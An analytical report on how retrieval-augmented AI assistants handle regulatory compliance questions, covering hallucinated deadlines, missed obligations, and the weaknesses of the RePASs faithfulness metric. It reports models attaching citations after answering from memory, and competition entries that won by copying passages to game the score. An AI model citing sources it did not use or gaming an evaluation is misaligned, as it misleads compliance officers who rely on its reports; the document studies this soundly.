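Dates and deadlines seem particularly prone to error. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied answers about financial data in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*. In one answer, a small model gave 15 May as the date for an earnings figure that the source dated 31 March 2025. The researchers then trained models to match their sources more closely. Of the remaining errors, 55% were missing dates or periods that the retrieved document contained, and another 28% were incorrect times.

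Financial data is not law, but a deadline also depends on a detail that is easy to leave out, the event that starts the clock. Two of the bank's 72-hour limits start from different events, so an answer that mentions "the 72-hour deadline" without its starting point begins to merge the two rules.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models often failed to correct users' mistaken legal assumptions. Retrieval may not help much, because the mistaken assumption is part of the search. A question that mentions 96 hours is more likely to retrieve the Digital Omnibus proposal, which gives the model a passage that seems to confirm the mistake.

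### Citations added after the fact

Any of these wrong answers could cite Article 33, which is the right article. The model usually generates a citation the same way as the rest of the text, but readers tend to treat it as a record of where the claim came from.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim, and faithful only if the document also helped to cause the claim. An answer can therefore be faithful in the usual sense, with every claim supported by the passages, and still have unfaithful citations. For example, a model might state the 72-hour deadline because it remembers it from training, then cite a passage that happens to mention it, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

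To test for this, the researchers had Command R+, a model built for RAG, answer questions from five passages. They then took a short phrase from a cited statement, added it to the end of a different passage, and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

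Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model and added a control with nothing pasted in. The control matters most for passages the model had already cited for something else, because it may well cite them again anyway. For relevant passages the model had not previously cited, the citation moved to the passage with the pasted words for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on web text. In one case, pasting "Heath Ledger plays the" moved the citation from an article about the actor to a plot summary of a Batman episode.

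But Khan and Bhuyan concede that once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it could simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The experiment shows that citations follow wording, but not that the original answer came from memory.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal computation of a model with 8 billion parameters. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of the computation between the two runs to see which ones affected citation. Citation depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. When they strengthened the parts that controlled citation, the model produced over 90% of the missing citations, and its answers were about as accurate as before. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes,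 at least in this model and on simple questions such as what the capital of Uganda is. A shortcut based on matching names would work badly in a rulebook, where hundreds of provisions mention the same firms and regulators.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether claims come from the model's memory. They changed a number in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. If the answer still contained the original number, it must have come from memory. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify. The rate depended on the size of the change. When dates were shifted by two to five years, the two largest Qwen models answered from memory 4.6% and 8.5% of the time, compared with 16.3% and 17.6% when dates were shifted by more than a century.

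In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims made from memory had a citation, even though the cited passage had been edited to contain a different number. Well-known facts were the most affected. One model ignored the edited passage for 13% of the facts it could recall without any passages, compared with 3% of the facts it could not.

A model is likely to have learned the 72-hour deadline in training. If the Digital Omnibus becomes law and the firm updates its index, an assistant might still answer 72 hours and cite the amended article. That error would only make the bank early, but if a new law shortened a deadline, the same error would make it late.

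It isn't clear how far these results apply to the leading models. Among the Qwen models, the larger ones tended to rely more on memory. But in about a quarter of cases, the largest model's answer included the number in the passage, the number from memory, and a warning that the source looked wrong, which is what a compliance officer would want.

Whether the model used Article 33 hardly matters if the officer opens it and finds that it supports the claim. It matters when nobody reads the cited text, because the citation is then the only evidence. Software may not catch the problem either. Abbas and colleagues tried entailment models, which estimate whether one sentence follows from another, and these did no better than chance at picking out claims the answering model had made from memory.

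### Listing claims under the rule that supports them

Ju and Lee designed their format to prevent a model from adding citations after it has written the answer. An ordinary free-form answer names its sources on the last line. In their format, the model lists claims under each rule's identifier, with paragraph numbers, before it writes the answer. For the bank, the list would start with "GDPR Article 33", followed by the duty to notify the authority, the time limit and the exception for low-risk breaches.

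They compared the two formats on RegOps-Bench, their set of questions about Korean research-funding rules. Citation precision is the share of the articles cited in an answer that are on the reference list, and citation recall is the share of the articles on the reference list that the answer cites. Claim precision and recall work the same way for individual statements.

| Model and format | Citation precision | Citation recall | Claim precision | Claim recall |
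|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, free-form | 40.0% | 51.1% | 31.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, per-rule | 57.1% | 46.5% | 40.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, free-form | 57.0% | 56.3% | 36.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, per-rule | 68.0% | 53.6% | 43.2% | 47.4% |

With both models, the per-rule answers contain fewer wrong citations but leave out more. The smaller model loses almost ten points of claim recall.

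The format may not account for all of the gain in precision. The per-rule prompt also lists the conditions in the question and tells the model to look for exceptions, which the free-form prompt doesn't do. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, citation precision rises from 52.6% with ordinary RAG to 65.7% with the full method, but the full method also includes better retrieval. With ordinary RAG, the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B scores 52.3%, almost the same as Gemini, so using a stronger model barely improved citation precision on its own.

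The benefit also depends on what the search returns. When Ju and Lee gave Qwen3.6-35B all the right articles mixed with similar wrong ones, precision was 85.2% with the per-rule format and 82.3% without it, so the gain shrank from 11 points to 3. The format probably helps most when the search has missed the right articles and a free-form answer would cite whatever it returned instead.

All these scores accept a citation if the article is right, even if the paragraph is wrong. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), which classifies the errors of legal AI agents, treats a wrong paragraph as a separate error. That error could be serious for the bank, because one paragraph grants the weekend extension and another paragraph of the same article withdraws it for banks. When Ju and Lee required the exact paragraph or item wherever the reference list gave one, the per-rule format's F1 score, which combines precision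 and recall, fell from 54.9 to 38.1.

The format also doesn't guarantee that the claims come from the rule. It stops the model from writing a claim first and then looking for a source, but the model can still write "Article 33" and fill in the list from memory. Changing a number in the passages, as Abbas and colleagues did, would show how often this happens.

### Are half the claims really wrong?

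Ju and Lee also ran Qwen3.6-35B with only the right articles in the prompt. Claim precision was still only 50.0% with the per-rule format and 47.5% without it. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about half of the model's claims about the rules in its prompt were wrong.

Strict marking accounts for some of the apparent misstatements. A language model compares each claim in an answer with a list of reference claims. A claim with the same meaning as a reference claim gets full credit, one that misses a condition, an exception or a numerical limit gets half, and anything else gets none. A true statement that isn't on the list therefore counts as an error, and a prompt that asks for exceptions will tend to produce such statements. A score of 50% could mean that every claim lacks a condition, which would be alarming for a bank, or that half the claims are perfect and the rest are true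 but superfluous, which would only waste some of the officer's time.

Two other results suggest that the scores depend heavily on how answers are marked. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from ordinary search results, reached a claim precision of only 53.7% with the full method, although one would expect a much stronger model to misread far fewer rules. Qwen3.6-35B's claims had an F1 score of 33.1 on questions from the official FAQ and 43.6 on questions a language model wrote, while its citations were about equally accurate on both, so the claim score may depend partly on how the reference answer is written.

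But the model also made real omissions. It had only the right articles to choose from, so its citation precision was almost perfect. Its citation F1 score was 76.0, which means it left out roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the articles. The reference lists include some unnecessary rules, which accounts for some of the omissions but probably not all of them.

The share of claims that are false is therefore probably well below half, but a lawyer would have to read the rejected claims to determine how far below. The marking is also too lenient for compliance purposes in one respect. A claim that the bank may use the weekend extension could earn half credit even if it omitted the exception for banks, and a bank that acted on it would file late.

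### Is a false citation worse than a missing one?

Ju and Lee accept the loss of recall because they consider a false citation far more dangerous than a missing one, which in their view only makes the answer incomplete. But in compliance, an incomplete answer can also lead to a breach, as when the bank never learns of the four-hour deadline.

Their view is more convincing when the citation will be passed on to others. A bank that justifies a decision to its supervisor with a rule that doesn't apply will lose credibility. A false citation can also support an exemption that doesn't exist, so the bank fails to report. In both cases, the officer could have found the error by reading the cited article, but an answer that leaves out a duty gives the officer no article to check.

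The per-rule format allows claims only under a rule, so an answer that omits a rule normally omits its duties too. This is more serious than omitting only the citation, because if the answer stated the duty, the officer could look for the source.

For every 100 articles that the questions require, Qwen3.6-35B's free-form answers find about 56 and add about 42 false citations, while its per-rule answers find about 54 and add about 25. The per-rule format thus avoids about 17 false citations but misses about three more required articles. By these estimates, which come from averages, the format is worth using only if a missed article is less than about six times as bad as a false citation.

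An officer can usually dismiss a false citation in a few minutes, whereas a missed report can lead to a penalty. The per-rule format is therefore probably a poor choice for a bank that uses the assistant to find out what its duties are. It makes more sense for a bank that already keeps a reliable list of its duties and uses the assistant to find the exact provisions. However, answers in both formats omit around 45 of every 100 required articles, which matters far more than the three-article difference between the formats.

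## How can anyone tell which obligations an answer has left out?

Someone who compares each sentence of an answer with the rules can find false statements but still miss an omitted obligation, because every sentence in the answer may be true. For example, the bank's officer checks Article 33 and never learns of the DORA report.

Language models have the same difficulty when they check other models' work. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of medical consultation notes, each with one sound note and one that contained a single flaw. LLM judges (language models that grade another model's output) scored each note against a transcript of the consultation. They ranked the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's setup, when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a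 missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. The judges had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may understate what a judge with more computing time can do.

Asking the judges more carefully whether anything was missing barely helped. Having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one worked better. The more sensitive version found 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. For a compliance answer, the list would contain duties instead, and any errors or gaps in it would weaken the check.

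### Three yardsticks for completeness

A tester could check an answer against a list of the obligations in the retrieved passages, those in the whole rulebook, or those that bind the firm in the case at hand.

Checking an answer against the retrieved passages is the easiest method to automate because the software already has them. RePASs, the score that Gokhan and colleagues designed for regulatory answers, uses this method for its coverage term. Checking against the whole rulebook also catches duties that the retriever missed, but someone must first find every duty in the rulebook. Checking against the duties that apply in a particular case requires the facts of the case as well. This method excludes duties that don't apply and includes any that come from contracts or national laws outside the document collection.

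Suppose the bank's collection holds the GDPR, DORA and the delegated regulation on deadlines, but the retriever returns only Article 33 of the GDPR. The assistant's answer accurately states the article's three main duties. The bank itself lost the data, has classified the incident as major, and knows that the theft affects its clients' financial interests. A contract also requires it to inform a business partner.

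| Duty | In the answer | Passages | Rulebook | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the data protection authority | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Document the breach | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| A supplier that loses the data must alert the bank | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Write to the people whose data it is | No | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Send the supervisor an initial notification | No | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Send the supervisor an intermediate report | No | | ✓ | ✓ |
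| Send the supervisor a final report | No | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Inform clients under DORA | No | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Inform the business partner | No | | | ✓ |
| **Score** | | **3 of 3** | **3 of 8** | **2 of 8** |

The answer gets full marks on the passage yardstick, yet it omits six of the eight duties that bind the bank.

Checking whether an answer includes everything that matters in a case requires a reference answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares each answer with an authoritative one, without using the retrieved text. If the authoritative answer allows an appeal only within thirty days, an answer that allows the appeal without mentioning the deadline counts as incomplete. This works for test questions, but a bank has no authoritative answer to a new question. The most it can prepare in advance is a list of duties and the facts that trigger each one.

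### How small omission rates add up

If an assistant reports each applicable duty with probability 0.95 and omissions are independent, it will report all the duties in a five-duty case about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). For the eight duties in the table, the figure falls to 66%. To report all five duties in 95% of answers, the assistant would need to report each one about 99% of the time.

Omissions are rarely independent. The three reports to the supervisor come from the same few articles, so a system that misses one will probably miss the others. When omissions cluster like this, more answers are complete, but the incomplete ones omit more duties on average. If a system finds each of five duties 95% of the time, between 75% and 95% of its answers will be complete. The share is 75% if no answer omits more than one duty, and 95% if the duties always go missing together. A vendor that reports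 only that its product finds 95% of duties therefore hasn't told the bank how often an answer is incomplete.

An average can also hide duties that systems regularly omit. *CA-RAG* (2026) examined omissions in long documents about data sharing. For a section on transfers to third parties, standard RAG often retrieved the general data-sharing policies but left out safeguards such as standard contractual clauses and impact assessments.

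### Extracting obligations automatically

Software can draft the list of duties from the rules. The simplest method is a classifier that marks whether each sentence states an obligation. Gokhan and colleagues had GPT-4 label sentences from regulatory documents and then trained a version of LegalBERT on those labels. Such a classifier may reproduce GPT-4's mistakes, and its yes-or-no label doesn't record who has the duty or when it applies.

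*ComplianceNLP*, published in April 2026, extracts more detail. It covers US securities rules, the EU's MiFID II rules on investment services, and the Basel III standards for banks. One shared model does three jobs:

- It marks the words that name things such as the regulated firm, the deadline or a threshold, using 23 categories.
- It labels each sentence as an obligation, permission, prohibition or recommendation.
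- It links each cross-reference to the provision it refers to.

The system then combines the results into a record of who must do what, under which condition, and according to which provision. If the system covered DORA, its record for Article 19 would show that a financial firm must report an incident to its supervisor if the incident is major.

On 1,847 sentences annotated by compliance experts, the F1 score was 92.7 for the type of rule and 91.3 for the marked words. The score for cross-references was lower, at 85.9 overall and 81.2 for Basel III, whose references often run through several revisions of the same standard. In a sample of 100 errors, 28 were failures to resolve references to other documents, and 19 came from hedged wording that left it unclear whether something was a duty.

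### Comparing obligations with a firm's policies

A list of obligations also lets a firm look for gaps in its own policies. For each obligation, *ComplianceNLP* compares embeddings to find the most similar policy clause. It adjusts the similarity score based on whether the two concern the same kind of thing, since a rule may use "credit institution" where the policy uses "bank". If the best match scores below 0.6, the system flags a potential gap, and a language model classifies it as compliant, a partial gap or a full gap.

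As described, this rule could miss a policy that copies the duty but gives the wrong deadline, because the two texts would have nearly identical embeddings. The description may be incomplete, because the paper reports that lowering the threshold to 0.45 catches more gaps, while under the stated rule lowering it would flag fewer.

The main test used 423 obligation–policy pairs from a single financial institution: 210 compliant, 128 partial gaps and 85 full gaps. The headline F1 score is 87.7, although the average across the three classes in the paper's breakdown is 86.1. More importantly for a compliance officer, the system missed 17 of the 85 full gaps. At a lower threshold it found 91% of them, but 27% of the full gaps it reported were wrong. The system most often missed gaps because the rule implied the duty without stating it, and next most often because of long chains of cross-references.

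The result comes from a single institution, so the policies all follow one firm's structure and vocabulary. They contain only 85 full gaps, which gives the F1 score for that class a margin of error of about 4 points. On 87 pairs from a European bank, the score was 84.1, and it rose to 86.3 after the researchers adapted the matching with 50 examples. Those scores are encouraging, but the 87 pairs included only 18 full gaps.

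The pairs also came from the institution's own compliance reviews, so a duty that its reviewers never considered is unlikely to be in the test. The system received each obligation already correctly extracted. When it had to extract the obligations itself from 150 documents, F1 fell to 83.4. The paper estimates that it missed about 2.1 obligations per 100 pages, or 0.7 at the lower threshold.

The institution then ran the system alongside its manual process for four months. Analysts confirmed 1,127 of the gaps the system flagged, and the manual process caught another 47 that the system had missed, for an estimated recall of 96.0%. This calculation leaves out every gap that both processes missed. The paper assumes that the manual process finds 90% of gaps and that the two processes' misses are nearly independent, and so lowers the estimate to 95.6%. But if the analysts found only half of the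 gaps the system missed, the system's recall would be about 92%. That is plausible, because people may also overlook implied duties, and 14 of the 47 known misses were implied duties under MiFID II.

A firm can also start from a fixed list of questions. Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026), in *CTRAG*, tested a system that checks 45 documents from one company against 240 questions derived from regulations and marks each one pass or fail. Its recall was 85% and its F1 score 78%. A skipped question on a fixed list leaves a visible blank, while an omission from a free-form answer doesn't. But the system can't find a duty that isn't on the list.

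### Surveys of a whole body of law

Complete lists are hard to make by hand. In 1982 the US Justice Department began counting federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers could only estimate that there were roughly 3,000. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues built STARA at Stanford for this kind of exhaustive survey (*What Is the Law?*, 2025).

STARA splits a legal code into its smallest numbered units and regroups them into pieces of about 1,000 words. It supplements each piece with the headings above it, the definitions of terms used in it, and the rest of any sentence split across units. The user describes which provisions are relevant, and a language model turns the description into detailed criteria. A model with 70 billion parameters then applies these criteria to the several thousand provisions that pass a keyword filter, or to the whole code if the user is willing to pay more.

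The researchers compared STARA's results with three lists that people had made.

| Survey | On the human list | New finds | Precision | Recall of the human list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions that create federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Provisions that require reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| San Francisco city commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

The official list of reports to Congress had only about a fifth of the provisions that STARA identified. Some of the new finds will be mistakes, and the precision figures come from samples of 50 results per survey, but errors could hardly explain a gap that large. The San Francisco search took 20 minutes and cost $0.86 in computing.

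The recall figures need more caution, because they cover only provisions that people had already found. The researchers who listed the crimes had searched for stock phrases about fines and imprisonment, so both they and STARA's keyword filter could miss a crime with unusual wording. Finding a provision is also easier than reporting it fully. In a sample of the crimes, STARA gave the offence, its severity and the penalty completely and correctly only 76% of the time. A list of duties made this way could include every duty but omit some of the conditions.

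LaborBench, the set of unemployment insurance questions later used to compare STARA with two commercial tools, is a harder test because it covers 50 states. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, built it from the US Labor Department's survey of state laws. They tested standard RAG with models from 2024, and the best F1 score was 0.69. On average, retrieval raised recall from 52% to 81%, but precision only from 45% to 57%. The models found more of the relevant laws but often included provisions that didn't do what the question asked about.

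Afane and colleagues measured an accuracy of 58% for Westlaw AI, 64% for Lexis+ AI and 83% for STARA. The commercial tools' F1 scores were 0.64 and 0.41, both lower than the score for answering yes to every question, which is 0.67 in the paper's results table and 0.73 in its text.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial tools. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question. Some of them had also helped build STARA, and they fully rechecked only STARA's apparent errors, which raised its accuracy to 92%. In a smaller check of three questions, they found that 3 of 8 apparent false alarms from Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 from Westlaw AI were also correct.

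Lexis+ AI's answers also changed with the number of states the researchers asked about at once. When they asked about three states instead of all 50, 12 of 24 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A firm can test its own assistant the same way, by asking about one regulator at a time and checking whether new duties appear.

The attorneys who prepared the Labor Department's survey missed 135 provisions. For California, they listed financial hardship as the only ground for waiving repayment of benefits, although the statute also allows a waiver when the employer induced the overpayment. For Michigan, they missed nine provisions across 31 questions. Afane and colleagues suggest that this happened because states use different terms for the same idea, or put the relevant words in a definition or cross-reference. Software has trouble with the same things, so people and software probably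 miss some of the same provisions.

STARA is in closed beta and covers American law, according to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a European bank can't use it as it is. But the method of checking every provision in turn would work on any rulebook, and the bank could compare the obligations it finds with a list its staff had made separately.

Suppose the staff found 40 duties and the software found 45, including 36 of the staff's 40, or 90%. If the software also found 90% of all duties, its 45 are 90% of a total of 50. The two lists contain 49 different duties, so about one is missing from both. This estimate depends on the staff and the software missing duties independently. If both tend to overlook implied duties, more than one is probably missing from both lists.

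## What does an automatic faithfulness score measure, and how can it be fooled?

A lawyer could take weeks to check a few hundred test answers against a list of duties, and someone has to make the list first. Developers therefore often use software to score the answers. An automatic faithfulness score estimates how well the retrieved passages support an answer. It needs no reference answer and costs little to run, so a developer can recalculate it after every change to the system.

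RePASs (Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score) also checks whether an answer omits obligations. But researchers have obtained near-perfect scores by copying text, and models without access to the rules have scored almost as well as the same models with access.

### The RePASs formula

Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RegNLP in Action*, another version of the paper that introduced ObliQA, set out the calculation. Software splits the retrieved passages and the answer into sentences. A small entailment model then compares every passage sentence with every answer sentence. For each pair, it estimates the probability that the passage sentence implies the answer sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. The score combines three terms:

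- Support (E): for each answer sentence, the software takes the highest probability that any passage sentence implies it. E is the average of these figures over the whole answer.
- Contradiction (C): the software does the same with the probabilities of contradiction.
- Obligation coverage (OC): a classifier picks out the passage sentences that state obligations. A larger entailment model then checks whether any sentence of the answer implies each one. An obligation counts as covered if the probability is above 0.7, and OC is the share covered.

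RePASs = (E − C + OC + 1) / 3

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so E − C + OC can range from −1 to 2. Adding 1 and dividing by 3 converts this to a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the retriever returns Article 33 of the GDPR, and the classifier finds four obligations in it. The assistant writes one sentence saying that the bank must notify the authority within 72 hours and another saying that it must explain any delay. If the support probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, E is 0.85. If both contradiction probabilities are 0.1, C is 0.1. The answer covers two of the four obligations, so OC is 0.5. RePASs is (0.85 − 0.1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.75.

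Support measures whether the passage implies the answer, while coverage measures whether the answer implies the obligation. If an answer tells the bank to notify the authority of *every* breach, without the exception for low-risk ones, support should fall because Article 33 doesn't imply this broader duty. Coverage should stay the same, because a bank that must report every breach must also report the risky ones.

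If the answer limits the duty to high-risk breaches, support should stay high, because Article 33 does imply that the bank must report those, and only coverage should fall. Even with a perfect entailment model, each of these errors would therefore affect only one of the three terms. The 0.7 threshold also rules out partial credit in coverage, so an obligation at 0.69 counts as missed and one at 0.71 as fully covered.

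### Why an irrelevant answer scores 0.333

Suppose the officer asks about the stolen data and the assistant replies with a remark about the weather. The passages neither support nor contradict the remark, and it covers no obligation, so all three terms are zero and the score is (0 − 0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.333.

An answer scores below 0.333 only if its contradiction score exceeds its support and coverage scores combined. In a 2025 competition that used RePASs, three submissions averaged below 0.333, so the remark about the weather would have scored higher than they did.

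The unearned 0.333 makes weak results look respectable. GPT-4's score of 0.455 in the same competition is only 18% of the way from 0.333 to 1, though it looks like nearly half marks. In a more extreme case, Deußer and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on the Abu Dhabi rules and tested it on Australian case law. Its answers covered 1.3% of the obligations in the retrieved passages, yet it scored 0.453.

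The formula also cannot give credit for a justified abstention. In *Grounded Answers from Multi-Passage Regulations*, Gokhan and Briscoe (2025) instruct their model to reply with a fixed sentence when the passages are incomplete or contradict each other. That sentence states no rule, so it should score about 0.333 whether or not abstaining was right. A guess that resembles any retrieved sentence would usually score higher. Tuning an assistant to raise its RePASs may therefore train it not to abstain, which would be bad for a compliance officer.

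### Best matches and averages

Taking the best match makes sense for a simple claim, because one supporting sentence is enough. It works less well when a rule and its exception are in different sentences. Suppose the assistant wrongly says the bank can use the weekend extension for an intermediate DORA report. The sentence that grants the extension could bring the support score close to 1. The sentence that withdraws it for banks should raise the contradiction score, but the entailment model compares sentences in isolation. If that sentence refers to the extension only by its paragraph number, the model can't connect it with weekends.

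The same method can also penalise good answers. If an answer combines two provisions in one sentence, there may be no single sentence in the passages that implies all of it. When Deußer and colleagues trained Teuken, a model with 7 billion parameters, to cover more of its passages, its support score fell from 0.944 to 0.877. They attribute the drop to longer answers that drew on several provisions, and they consider such answers better for compliance.

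In *MST-R*, Malviya, Dhingra and Singh (2024) gave the entailment model more context by having it compare groups of four sentences instead of single ones. For the same model's answers, measured support rose from 0.215 to 0.362, contradiction fell from 0.091 to 0.029, and RePASs rose from 0.41 to 0.49. Changing only the method of comparison therefore raised RePASs by 0.08, a larger gain than many that papers report for new systems.

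More passages also mean more chances of an accidental match. A correct sentence about the four-hour DORA deadline might appear to contradict a sentence about the 72-hour GDPR deadline, although the two deadlines concern different reports. Malviya and colleagues found pairs of sentences in the Abu Dhabi rulebooks to which the entailment model wrongly assigned a contradiction probability of at least 0.5.

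The problem is worse with court judgments. In Deußer and colleagues' tests, average contradiction was 0.13 to 0.37 on the rulebooks but 0.40 to 0.68 on Australian case law, even though the search worked much better on the case law. They explain that judgments set out arguments that the court rejects, so a correct summary of the outcome will contradict some of the text.

Averaging also lets true sentences hide a false one. One false sentence in a ten-sentence answer can lower support by at most 0.1 and raise contradiction by at most 0.1, so the score falls by no more than 0.067. In a 20-sentence answer, it falls by no more than 0.033. A developer would hardly notice a drop that small, but the false sentence might be the one that gives the bank its deadline.

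Coverage also counts every obligation equally. If the passages contain eight obligations, leaving one out lowers the score by 0.042, whether it is the duty to notify the financial supervisor or the duty to keep a record of the breach.

Very different answers can therefore get nearly the same score. In Deußer and colleagues' results on the rulebooks, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters scored highest, at 0.735. It covered 87.7% of the obligations, but its support was only 0.693, and its contradiction of 0.365 was the highest of any system. Qwen2.5-7B, with three sample answers in its prompt, scored 0.725. Its support was 0.971 and its contradiction 0.167, but it covered only 37.1% of the obligations. Although the two scores differ by only 0.010, DeepSeek's answers would be more useful to an officer who plans to verify everything and mainly fears omissions, and Qwen's to one who needs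 each statement to be reliable.

### How copied text won a competition

*Shared Task RIRAG-2025* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, held with a conference in January 2025, in which 19 teams built systems to answer regulatory questions. The organisers tested the systems on 446 unseen questions from ObliQA. Each system had to find the relevant passages and then write an answer, which the organisers scored with RePASs.

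| Entry | How it produced answers | E | C | OC | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic aiDias | Copied the retrieved passages | 0.987 | 0.062 | 0.993 | 0.973 |
| AUEB | Pasted together the obligation sentences | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| AUEB | Wrote several answers, chose one and refined it | 0.446 | 0.031 | 0.502 | 0.639 |
| AICOE | Prompted GPT-4o | 0.827 | 0.254 | 0.230 | 0.601 |
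| AUEB | Rewrote the obligations as an answer | 0.375 | 0.110 | 0.423 | 0.562 |
| Organisers' baseline | Prompted GPT-4 | 0.310 | 0.120 | 0.176 | 0.455 |

RePASs uses a classifier to find obligations. The AUEB team ran the same classifier on the retrieved passages and joined the sentences it picked out. The result scored 0.947, which the team called dubious because the system had not written an answer.

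Indic aiDias, the team of Malviya and colleagues, used an even simpler method and came first. They also proved that copying the passages earns the maximum score of 1 if every sentence implies itself and no two sentences in the rulebook contradict each other. Real entailment models don't quite meet these conditions, so copying scored 0.973 rather than 1. When the team removed the full stops from the copied passages, making each answer one very long sentence, the answers still scored 0.801 on ObliQA questions.

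*RAGulator* (Aushev, Kratkov and colleagues, 2025) independently found the same weakness. Returning a passage unchanged scored 95.0 out of 100, while answers written by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored between 48.6 and 70.1. The highest of those scores came from using beam search, which compares several possible continuations and keeps the most likely one. Beam search raised the score by 21 points with the same model and prompt. The paper credits it with keeping answers relevant, but it may have just produced wording closer to the passages.

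Copying works so well partly because the RePASs formula doesn't include the question. If the bank asks about stolen data and the retriever returns rules on insurers' capital, an assistant that copies those rules will score close to 1. Malviya and colleagues also gave a language model the questions along with the answers and had it rate the answers. It rated the Llama answers higher than copied passages, 3.91 to 2.82, whereas RePASs scored copying higher, 0.947 to 0.41. This shows that the two methods measure different things, though it doesn't prove that the Llama answers were correct.

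Coverage counts only the obligations in the retrieved text, so AUEB's pasted sentences scored 0.951 for coverage although its search found only 69% of the relevant passages on average. A poor search can even make full coverage easier by leaving fewer obligations to cover. Deußer and colleagues filter their passages partly because each extra one adds obligations that lower the score if the answer omits them. Filtering out irrelevant rules is sensible, but the score would also rise if the filter removed a relevant rule that the generator tended to omit.

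### Copied sentences against human experts

Gokhan and colleagues also used RePASs to score answers that experts at Abu Dhabi Global Market had given to real questions. The experts' answers scored 0.859, which the paper treats as a rough upper limit for automated systems, but AUEB's pasted sentences scored 0.088 higher.

The experts covered every obligation, so their coverage was 1.000, higher than AUEB's. They lost marks on support, at 0.837, and on contradiction, at 0.260. The entailment model probably misjudged sentences the experts wrote in their own words, though the experts may sometimes have contradicted their own rulebooks. Copied text avoids such misjudgments because each sentence has an exact match in the passages.

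The comparison isn't quite fair because the experts answered different questions. The researchers also scored the experts' answers against obligations the experts themselves had linked to each question, whereas AUEB's text had to cover whatever obligations its search returned. Still, a score that ranks a set of extracted sentences above a complete expert answer can't be used to measure expert quality.

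The score fell from 0.947 to 0.562 when AUEB had a language model rewrite the extracted obligations as an answer. Coverage fell from 0.951 to 0.423, which means more than half of the obligations were counted as missing. The language model probably omitted or distorted some of them, because models often drop conditions when they paraphrase. But the entailment model also marks an obligation as missing if it doesn't recognise a correct paraphrase. Someone would have to read the answers to find out how much of the drop came from each cause.

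AUEB then tried to improve the answers by repeatedly checking and revising them. The system wrote several answers, chose the one with the highest RePASs, and revised it to remove apparent contradictions and add missing obligations. This raised the score from 0.562 to 0.639. Support, contradiction and coverage each improved by 0.07 to 0.08, so the gain didn't come from one term alone.

The method is more promising than copying because it produces a written answer. But the system used RePASs to choose and revise its answers, and the organisers used RePASs to grade them, so some of the gain could come from wording that happens to suit the entailment model. A firm that wanted to use this method would need to test the results with a different measure, preferably by having a lawyer read the answers before and after revision.

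Gokhan and colleagues acknowledge in their overview that RePASs deals poorly with copied text. They propose a penalty for too much verbatim copying and a separate rating of fluency by a language model. These changes would stop the most obvious way to fool the score, but a compliance officer often wants the exact words of a rule. A penalty for copying would push the generator towards paraphrase, which can turn "must" into "may" and drop exceptions. It would be better to include the question in the calculation, so that an answer about a data breach scores higher for quoting Article 33 and lower for quoting an unrelated rule.

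### The same system with different scores

RePASs scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for systems with the same name. In *RegNLP in Action*, a baseline that combines BM25 search with GPT-4 scores 0.583 on 446 questions, with support of 0.769. In the competition's results, the baseline scores 0.455 on what appear to be the same questions, with support of only 0.310. Its recall@10 also rises from 64.2% to 76.1%, so the researchers may have changed the search, the reference passages or the scoring software.

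AUEB's rewritten answers scored 0.562, slightly below the GPT-4 baseline in the earlier paper and clearly above the baseline in the organisers' own results. The second comparison is sounder because both figures come from the same evaluation.

The experts' score also changed, from 0.859 to 0.810, in a later version of the ObliQA paper. Coverage is 1.000 in both versions, but support falls from 0.837 to 0.764 and contradiction rises from 0.260 to 0.334. The whole difference comes from the two terms that use the smaller entailment model. The cause could be a change to that model, a change to how the software splits sentences, or a different set of expert answers, but the figures alone don't show which.

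A bank therefore learns very little from a vendor that quotes a RePASs of 0.7. It would also need the three separate terms, the software version, and scores for other systems that the vendor ran on the same questions.

RePASs is still used despite these problems. Gokhan and Briscoe used it in November 2025 to compare search methods on questions that need several passages. Their best system scored 0.509, with support of 0.462 and contradiction of 0.134. Its coverage was only 0.198, although they had prompted the model to list every relevant obligation.

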